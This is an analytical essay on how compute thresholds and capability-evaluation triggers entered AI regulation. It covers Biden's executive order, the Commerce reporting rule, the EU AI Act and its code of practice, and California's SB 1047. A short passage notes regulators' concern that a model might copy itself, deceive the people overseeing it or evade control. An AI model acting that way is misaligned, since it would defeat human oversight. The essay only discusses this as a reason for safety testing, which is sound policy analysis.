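In his testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), Matheny asked senators on 8 March to consider tracking where high-performance chips went and what people used them for, but he did not propose a compute threshold for models. This narrows the period in which RAND adopted the threshold. RAND staff may have taken the number from the July paper or from conversations with its authors.

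They could also have arrived at it separately. Alstott described 10^26 as "several times larger than any AI system made before", so anyone who wanted a round power of ten that exempted every existing model but might soon catch a new one would probably have chosen it. The idea of a compute threshold was also circulating outside the safety community's papers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that on 22 May 2023 OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and that three days later Microsoft said a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". Neither company gave the figure of 10^26.

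On this evidence, the number most likely came from the safety community, since nobody has produced an earlier use of it from the export-control side. The origin of the rule's form is less clear, because the order's cluster threshold is a rate in operations per second, like the older controls on computers, while a threshold on the total operations in a training run was new.

The people who wrote such rules acknowledged that the compute threshold was an imperfect starting point, according to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press report. (The report mistakenly gives the threshold for models as a rate per second.) Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, said the threshold was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit arm, saw no clear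 scientific support for using compute as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, thought the threshold had been chosen in good faith but was becoming obsolete as smaller models improved.

### The export-control bureau's reporting rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security was responsible for collecting the reports. It sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, just before the order's 90-day deadline. In September it proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

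Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. If a company had anything to declare, the bureau would send it detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau said it had used the order's technical conditions as the trigger and would update them as technology advanced.

This rule kept capability evaluations. Companies would have to submit red-team results on the same four subjects as in the order, along with any other dangerous capabilities they had found. The bureau also described the order as requiring "other information" about safety, reliability and national security risks, though the order's own list has no such item. An agency with long experience in counting operations was therefore asking for somewhat more information about what models could do than the President had specified. Most of its questions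 still came from section 4.2(a), and no answer would trigger a restriction.

The rule would have amended the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations on industrial surveys, using the Defense Production Act rather than the bureau's export powers. The act, a Korean War law, lets the government collect information about industries needed for national defence. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the bureau's head, Alan Estevez, linked the proposal to the bureau's long history of such surveys. The bureau argued that test results would show whether models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether the country should prepare for enemies who used them to develop weapons. Neither argument depends on the safety community's concern about AI systems escaping human control.

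Four months later the same bureau issued the AI Diffusion rule. The bureau had been willing to consider test results when it only wanted information, but it relied on a count of operations to decide what companies could lawfully do. This is nearly the reverse of what Heim and Koessler had recommended. It adds some evidence for the influence of export-control habits, although a licensing rule also needs more certainty than a survey does.

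The reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). By then the administration had reported more than a hundred completed actions under the order in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). No test result triggered a legal restriction under Biden's order during the fifteen months it was in effect.

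### Security testing as a rival source

The testing provisions may have drawn on military and computer security practice as well as on the safety community. Armed forces have long used red teams, groups that play the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan, and computer security specialists adopted the term for people who try to break into a client's systems. The order's definition of AI red-teaming comes from this tradition. It describes a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by dedicated teams using adversarial methods.

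The reporting list, by contrast, concerns what a model can do. A model that writes a working cyberattack on request may have no flaw in the usual sense, because it is doing a difficult task well. The order put tests of such capabilities under a definition written for finding flaws, which suggests that drafters combined the vocabulary of computer security with the list from the July commitments.

NIST had also begun work on AI risks before GPT-4 came out. It released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and the order asked it for benchmarks to evaluate capabilities that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST already had experience with tests that carry legal consequences. Since 1995 it has helped run a programme in which accredited laboratories test encryption products against a federal standard. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect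 sensitive information must choose products that have passed, a requirement that did not originate in the AI safety community.

The Energy Department was the agency most likely to have its own reason for testing AI models. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons and hold classified knowledge that an evaluator may need to judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is dangerous. The order directed the department to build tools that could evaluate whether AI could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats, and that could also assess abilities models might soon acquire. Weapons scientists could have wanted such tests without knowing any AI safety research. Even so, the order required the department to consult AI companies and outside evaluators as appropriate, and to use existing solutions.

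The order also asked the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The department's report to the President had to include recommendations on regulating the models, including "requirements for safety evaluations". This assignment to a security department was the order's clearest opening for a future rule based on evaluations.

Two documents from 2023 offer some evidence of what security experts would have proposed on their own. In March, Matheny recommended that Homeland Security's cyber red teams keep up with developments in AI, and that the government consider rules based on an evaluation of AI's risks and benefits. He did not propose testing commercial models for dangerous abilities before release, though he had extensive experience in both security and AI policy. His list was short, so the omission is weak evidence. By 20 July,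 CNAS, a national security think tank, was recommending evaluations around the release of "frontier" models in its *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023). This response came two weeks after *Frontier AI Regulation* promoted the same term, and was probably not independent of it.

Security agencies could plausibly have produced the tests for cyberattacks and weapons on their own, since they had the expertise and a reason to use it. Extending those tests to commercial products would have been a larger step, because the encryption programme controls only what the government uses. Without the safety community, the tests would most likely have been narrower, arrived later and applied first to models the government wanted to buy.

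They are less likely to have asked whether a model could copy itself or deceive the people overseeing it. Computer security has a precedent in worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, and the order's word "propagation" may reflect it. But a worm does what its author wrote it to do. The concern that a model might evade control without anyone intending it had been central to AI safety research for years, and it has no comparable history in the military, NIST or the weapons laboratories.

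## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Biden's order described dangerous models by their abilities but used compute to decide who had to report. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, links the two more closely by making capability the legal test and presuming that a model above a compute threshold meets it. EU law on digital markets already worked in much the same way, which suggests that the design came from outside both export control and the AI safety community.

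### Articles 51 and 52 step by step

The Act regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A company that develops one and puts it on the EU market is its *provider*. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open models. Their duties are heavier if a model carries *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact.

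The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve.

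The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It describes the figure as an initial threshold, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

Take the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out what happens next:

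1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will, which is usually before training ends.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines this argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The provider might submit benchmark results well below those of the leading models.
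3. The Commission accepts the argument or rejects it as insufficiently substantiated. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

Test results can therefore take a model out of the class, but the provider must prove that the model lacks an ability. The relative definition makes this easier as a model ages. A model of this size was near the frontier in mid-2024 and is far behind it now, so its provider could win the argument about capability even though the model is no safer than before.

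A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, could perform as well as the leading models by reasoning at length and making many attempts at each problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model does enough computing when it answers. Read literally, Article 51 also covers the model below the threshold, and its provider should notify the Commission. But the provider has no official benchmark for determining when its model has caught up with the most advanced ones.

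The Commission can designate such a model itself, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces. In outline, they are:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute
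- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to the model
- the number of registered end users

After designation, the provider has the same duties as the provider of the larger model. It can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and must wait another six months before asking again if the Commission refuses.

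Annex XIII does not weight its criteria or set a passing score for evaluations. The Commission could designate a model mainly because many companies use it or mainly because of its test results. In the second case, the procedure would be an evaluation-based coverage trigger. The criteria also include training compute, although the procedure exists largely to cover models below the compute threshold.

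The Commission used compute again to decide when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. According to its FAQ on the guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could have asked whether the modification added a dangerous ability, but that is far harder for a small company to check than compute.

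### A law designed around intended use

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no compute threshold and no test for dangerous capabilities. It followed EU product-safety law, which sets requirements that goods such as toys, lifts and machinery must meet before they go on sale, and it classified AI systems by *intended purpose*. Software for ranking job applicants was high-risk, but similar software for sorting holiday photographs was not. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, according to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the later political deal.

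Once a system was classed as high-risk, Article 9 of the 2021 proposal required its provider to test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider had set beforehand and that suited the system's purpose. EU officials had put performance testing into a draft AI law more than two years before Anthropic published its first policy. These tests were meant to show that a system did its job reliably, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model is very good at something its developer does not want it to do.

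Classification by purpose works badly for a model that has no particular purpose. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, calls such models "undefined and mouldable digital plasticine" and argues that the product-safety approach cannot deal with them. (A *foundation model* is a large model that others can adapt to many uses.)

In the Council, where EU governments negotiated their position, Slovenia's presidency left general-purpose AI out of the Act in 2021, and France's brought it back in 2022. In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the governments agreed to extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and to settle the details later. Kutterer points out that a provider could have avoided these requirements by excluding high-risk uses in its terms.

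The European Parliament went further in its position of 14 June 2023. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) notes that this position put the term "foundation model" into the legal text for the first time. Its Article 28b applied to every foundation model, whatever its size or risk category. Providers would have had to test their models, involve independent experts, and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to document the risks they could not remove.

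Parliament had thus proposed compulsory testing of foundation models a month before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. The text had no compute or capability threshold, so it required testing without making evaluation results a regulatory trigger. Its list of risks comes from product safety and human rights law, and does not mention weapons or loss of control. The lawmakers leading the work did know about the AI safety debate, since in April they had published an open letter responding to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in training the largest models.

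### The tiers proposed in autumn 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text. At a meeting on 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested good practice for all foundation models and further duties for some, such as evaluations or outside audits, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023).

Spain, then holding the Council presidency, circulated a more detailed paper on 17 October, which Euractiv obtained. *Statement GPAI AI Act* (2024), by the French AI association Hub France IA, describes the paper's three tiers. Every foundation model would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones, identified by computing power, would have more. The third tier would cover widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of users. Techzine's *AI Act takes shape* gives the thresholds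 for this tier as 10,000 professional customers or 45 million end users.

Google's *non paper AIA tiered approach* (2023) argued that any extra tier should depend on a model's performance in evaluations of its output, and rejected compute, user numbers and training data as criteria. Google, which the rule would regulate, was thus proposing evaluations as the trigger for coverage. This is one of two responses from that period that do not fit the idea that safety advocates wanted evaluations while others counted inputs. Google also wanted voluntary codes to define the evaluations, so the law itself would have contained no fixed threshold. But Google DeepMind staff had helped write the main safety paper on model evaluations five months earlier, so the company's view was hardly independent of the safety community.

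*Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, by RCG, a Spanish-language research group on global catastrophic risks, recommended compute thresholds to determine which models the law would cover. Under its proposal, independent auditors would have had to test those models for abilities such as autonomous replication and deception. The paper cites the 2023 papers by Shevlane, Kinniment, Anderljung and their colleagues. These citations show that the safety community's research had reached people lobbying on the Act, but not that any negotiator acted on it.

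Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023) reported that the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiers after their meeting of 24 October but had not settled how to identify a "high impact" model. On 7 November, Spain proposed adversarial evaluations of high-impact models and exclusive enforcement powers for the Commission, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

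France, Germany and Italy then objected to binding rules for foundation models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct without a system of sanctions. They defended the original product-safety design, arguing that the risk lay in how people used AI and so the law should regulate applications. Mistral, a French developer, had also complained loudly about the cost of compliance, according to Stanford CRFM (2023). Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that the three governments were still withholding support from the Spanish text at the end of November.

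Parliament and the three governments disagreed mainly about whether to regulate the models at all, and cared much less about the choice between compute and tests. In the deal of 8 December, Parliament got binding duties for all general-purpose models, but the heaviest applied only to those with systemic risk. The three governments got a code of practice that providers could use to comply, although the Commission could fine providers who broke the underlying law. The deal dropped the separate tier for widely used systems and made its user numbers criteria for designating models as having systemic risk.

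### Where 10^25 came from

The Commission partly explained the figure at a press briefing three days after the deal. An official said it was meant to capture roughly the frontier models of the time and that the scientific literature associated numbers of this size with the most advanced models, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The official would not say whether it covered GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. Companies would have to work that out themselves, and the Commission insisted that it had not written the rules with particular companies in mind, as Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* also reported.

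Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so 10^25 was the highest power of ten that would have covered it. The American threshold of 10^26 exempted every existing model. The EU evidently wanted its stricter duties to apply to some of them, which is enough to explain why its threshold was lower.

Negotiators had considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, according to Kutterer, who cites The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. With a threshold of 10^21, the law would have treated GPT-3, a 2020 model trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, as one of the most capable in the world. The width of the range suggests that negotiators agreed to use a compute threshold before they had much idea where to set it.

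Kutterer attributes the idea of regulating capable models by compute to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and says that the deal adopted the "simple" approach in *Frontier AI Regulation*. This is the most direct published attribution to the safety community, but the evidence for it is weak. Her source for the centre's role is a 2022 study, co-written by Lennart Heim, of how fast training compute had grown. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives 10^26 as its example, and she offers no evidence from the negotiators about why they chose a tenth of that.

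The community therefore probably supplied the idea of a compute threshold for models, either directly or through the American order, which Biden signed 39 days before the deal. The order cannot have been the source of the Spanish paper, which came out 13 days earlier. The figure itself most likely came from looking at GPT-4, but no public document names the person who proposed it.

### A design from the Digital Markets Act

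The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in September 2022, imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online platforms. It has almost the same sequence of steps as Articles 51 and 52:

| Step | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Significant impact on the EU market, an important gateway for businesses, and an entrenched position | High-impact capabilities |
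| Number that creates a presumption | €7.5 billion in EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, plus 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Deadline for notifying the Commission | Two months | Two weeks |
| How to contest it | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the company exceptionally fails the legal test | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk |
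| Cases below the number | Designation after a market investigation | Designation using Annex XIII |

The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act both let a company present, "with its notification, sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception although it meets the requirement. Separate drafters might both think of a rebuttable presumption, but they are unlikely to choose the same words for it. The user figures are equally strong evidence of borrowing. Spain's October paper included both 10,000 business users and 45 million end users, the same pair as in the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Services Act also uses 45 million but has no figure for business users. Annex XIII of the AI Act keeps only the 10,000 figure, which again creates a presumption about market impact.

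Commentators noticed the similarity at the time. Gulf News compared the proposed tiers to the Digital Services Act in October 2023. Kutterer, working from a leaked draft of 7 December, wrote that the deal "leaned on" elements of both laws and that the right of rebuttal resembled the one for gatekeepers. She was interpreting the text, and no drafter has publicly confirmed the borrowing, but the matching words and numbers make it close to certain.

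Microsoft and Apple have both successfully rebutted the presumption in the Digital Markets Act. In February 2024, the Commission accepted Microsoft's arguments for its Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service, and Apple's for iMessage. Two months later, it designated Apple's iPad operating system, which had not met the numerical thresholds. Providers of AI models can therefore reasonably expect the equivalent parts of the AI Act to matter in practice.

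Competition officials had wanted a legal test that captured market power and a number that companies could check, so they presumed that a company met the test if it reached the number. The AI Act's drafters needed the same arrangement for capability. This precedent owes nothing to export control or AI safety research. A regulator with no AI safety advisers could have built Articles 51 and 52 from it, and might well have based the presumption on the number of users instead of compute.

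The AI Act's drafters had to look beyond the Digital Markets Act to decide which dangers to worry about. The preamble refers to risks that "international approaches" had identified, including lower barriers to making weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The companies' July 2023 commitments to the White House list these subjects in the same order, as does a voluntary code that the G7 countries published that October. The inclusion of self-copying again suggests the influence of the AI safety community. Articles 51 and 52 thus combine a procedure from digital-market law with a list of dangers that came at least partly from that community.

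### Evaluations under Article 55 and the code

Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the duties that apply once a model is classified as having systemic risk. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The article specifies no score, and no evaluation result automatically delays a release.

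The safety and security chapter of the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires signatories to define *risk tiers* for four kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each tier must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, although signatories may add other measures. At least one tier must be above the model's present level.

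Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model defines biological tier 2 as substantially helping a novice make a known pathogen, and considers this acceptable only with strong safeguards. During development it runs quick tests at set points, which it may define by training compute or other measures, and it runs fuller evaluations before release. If the results, with a safety margin, put the model in tier 2 and the safeguards are not ready, the provider may not go ahead until it has made the risk acceptable.

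The code uses evaluation results to trigger action, an approach that closely resembles the companies' own frontier safety policies. Each company still sets its own tiers, so two signatories could test equally capable models and reach different decisions. Unlike in 2023, a public authority can now ask a company to justify its tiers and results.

The names of the code's drafters are public. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drew on submissions from nearly a thousand participants. Nine of them were responsible for the safety and security chapter, in three working groups:

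| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Anderljung had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* and the AI safety community's papers on model evaluations and capability thresholds. Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, had been warning publicly about catastrophic AI risks since 2023. Their involvement is the best evidence of authorship in this history for the claim that the triggers came from the safety community. However, the group was broader than that community. Schaake was a former member of the European Parliament, and Samwald was a professor at a medical university in Vienna.

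Their task was also limited, because the Act already required evaluations and the European Commission ruled that the code could not change the criteria or thresholds for classifying models. Known members of the safety community therefore helped write the action triggers, while officials kept control of the coverage trigger.

Signing the code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Most of the relevant providers had signed by the summer of 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

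The Act also has its own evaluation-based trigger for action. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model, and Article 93 allows it to require safeguards if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, along with the power to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. A draft regulation sets out how the Commission would choose independent experts for evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

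EU product-safety law has long allowed national authorities to take a toy or an appliance from a shop, test it and order the manufacturer to recall it. Articles 92 and 93 apply much the same method to AI models. The code's tiers, by contrast, require a company to decide before testing what result would stop it from going ahead. Drafters could have found the recall mechanism in ordinary product law, but the requirement to decide in advance came from the frontier safety policies. People from the community that had promoted those policies helped write this requirement into the code.

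### The threshold in 2026

The 10^25 threshold is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's wider amendments to the Act, and Ansari still listed it as in force in September. It now covers far more than the handful of models the drafters had in mind. If the compute used to train the leading models has kept growing fourfold a year, it has risen nearly fiftyfold since the deal of December 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

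The Commission can change the number, add further thresholds or specify benchmarks through a *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the Council can block. Better training methods are a reason to lower the number, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, since models above the threshold may prove less risky than expected and smaller companies will start to cross it. A comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons makes both points about the EU, saying that many models were probably already above the threshold and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

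Under the Act, the European Commission can designate a capable model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. The Commission's account of its first year of supervision describes notifications and technical discussions with providers but mentions no designations under Annex XIII.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Commission has no independent technical means of checking a developer's compute figure. But providers at least know how to calculate it. Benchmarks would bring coverage closer to the Act's legal test, but the Commission would then have to specify what a model must be able to do to count as one of the most advanced. The Act's text still doesn't specify this, nearly three years after the deal.

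## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

A February 2024 California bill used benchmarks to help decide which models it covered and let developers use test results to avoid most of its duties. Legislators removed both provisions within five months. The state laws that followed base coverage on compute and money.

### SB 1047 as introduced

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, on 7 February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the figure in Biden's executive order, and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on commonly used benchmarks. Because of this second, evaluation-based trigger, a developer that matched a larger model's performance with less compute would still have had to comply.

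A covered developer had to consider whether its model had a "hazardous capability". This meant that the model could make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon that killed large numbers of people, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The procedure was as follows:

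1. Before training, the developer decides whether it can "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model will have a hazardous capability or come close to one. It may do so if the model will score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be safe.
2. If it can, it certifies this to a new state office under penalty of perjury, and most of the other duties fall away.
3. If it can't, it may still train the model, but it must first secure the weights, be able to shut the model down, and write a protocol that names the test results that would clear the model. It may not start if an unreasonable risk of disaster remains.
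4. After training, it runs the tests. If the model passes, the developer can certify it then.
5. If the model fails, the developer must add safeguards before release, and may not release it while an unreasonable risk remains.

Like the EU Act, this approach treated the amount of compute used to train a model as a reason to suspect it was risky, but allowed evidence about the model's capabilities to remove that suspicion. The EU requires a provider to persuade the Commission, whereas a Californian developer would have certified its own model.

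In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help to write it. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill for legislators, lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The AI safety community's part in the bill is therefore on the public record, unlike its part in Biden's order, although the record does not show who wrote which clause. Wiener, who introduced the bill, turned down some of what advocates wanted, including a requirement for a licence to train models above a certain size.

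Wiener told the committee that 10^26 was about ten times the compute used to train the largest existing models. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, but its performance on any one task is harder to predict. Because of this, and because tests of current models had shown warning signs, he considered it prudent to start testing models for danger when their training compute exceeded 10^26.

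### Why the tests disappeared from the coverage rules

The benchmark clause was removed first. The Judiciary Committee thought it unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups said nobody could tell what the definition meant in practice. They also objected to the compute threshold, arguing that small models could be more dangerous than large ones.

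In June, Wiener replaced the clause with a cost condition. The bill now covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. He said he was "not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a report of a public meeting he held to defend the bill.

This changed how the bill would age. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, pointed out that the original definition would have covered more models as training methods improved, while the new one would cover fewer as computing got cheaper. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations might already cost only $70 million. At that price, a developer could stay within the $100 million limit and use:

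(100 ÷ 70) × 10^26 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

If the price halved, the figure would rise to 2.9 × 10^26. Under the new definition, falling computing costs would have exempted models from the law, but startup advocates continued to object that costs would fall.

The exemption for models without hazardous capabilities lasted two weeks longer. A developer that wanted to avoid the bill's precautions had to judge whether a model would be hazardous before training it. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer could not test a model before training it and could not train it before showing that it was safe. That was an exaggeration, since the bill allowed developers to train under precautions and gave them a second chance to clear the model afterwards. Heim and Koessler gave the difficulty of judging a model before it is trained as a reason to use compute to decide which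 models are covered.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, repeated the Chamber's complaint and added a different reason for abolishing the exemption. It argued that exempting some advanced models made "little sense" because the bill was based on the assumption that such models were inherently risky above a certain amount of compute. This claim was stronger than Wiener's because the committee treated compute as a reason to regulate models regardless of their test results, while he had treated it as a reason to test them.

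The committee did not think 10^26 would always be the right number. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, and models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. It therefore let a state body change the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold. The committee also worried about fine-tuning, because a company would become responsible for somebody else's model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The original developer would therefore have had to answer for almost anything other people did to its model.

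In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explained further changes to the bill on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Developers would no longer have to specify their tests before training, because testing is a process of trial and error. They would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance". The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

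The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version passed at the end of August, used only compute and cost to decide which models were covered. It still used capabilities as a trigger for action, since a developer could not release a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers had to test for that risk, but the bill did not specify a score they had to meet. The bill, which had a sponsor from the AI safety community, had originally used capability tests for both coverage and action, but the final version used them only for action. That fits the explanation that the kind of trigger depends on its task rather than the drafters' tradition.

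### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that the debate was about whether to regulate by cost and number of computations or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so, and that a law about large models could give the public a false sense of security.

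The June amendments had made the bill more vulnerable to this objection by removing its coverage of smaller models with comparable performance. But the original bill would not have fully addressed it either, because a small model trained on viral genomes might be dangerous and still do badly on benchmarks of general ability. Unlike Biden's order, SB 1047 had no separate, lower threshold for such models.

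Newsom's own criteria were whether a system operated in high-risk environments, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These criteria concern use, so they have the same weakness as the European Commission's 2021 proposal when a model has no particular purpose. He also wanted regulation to follow "empirical evidence and science" and praised the US AI Safety Institute's work, but he did not propose a capability threshold. His message shows that a politician outside the AI safety community could see the weakness of an input metric, but it is poor evidence that he would have arrived at evaluation-based triggers himself.

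### Objections to compute and the replies

One objection is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Two years is three halvings, so matching a model that took 10^26 operations would then take:

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

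Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the leading developers benefit from better methods too. They usually spend the savings on more capable models, so the most capable models at any given time are still likely to be above the threshold. This is a good reply if the purpose is to watch the frontier, but not if it is to control a fixed danger, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, because that ability takes less compute to reach every year. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would also cover many more harmless models.

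*Distillation* raises a related problem. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and pass on much of its ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with several small open models, using about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model. Take a model with 32 billion parameters that has trained on 18 trillion tokens, which requires about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Training it on another 10 billion tokens of a larger model's output adds:

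6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^10 ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 operations

That is less than 0.1% of the total, which remains far below 10^26 operations. A counterargument is that somebody had to build the larger model first. If that model was above the threshold, its developer should already have tested it, and regulators would have had some warning. But the company that distils the larger model may have no duties, and may release the smaller one without the original safeguards.

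The extra computation that a model uses to reason at length or make many attempts is harder to deal with, because it does not count as training. It is sometimes said in reply that such computation is expensive and that users must pay for it again with every question. That is true of a service with millions of users, but somebody planning an attack may need only one good answer. Suppose that the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes a million tokens each time. At two operations per parameter per token, the total is:

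2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^6 × 1,000 = 8 × 10^20 operations

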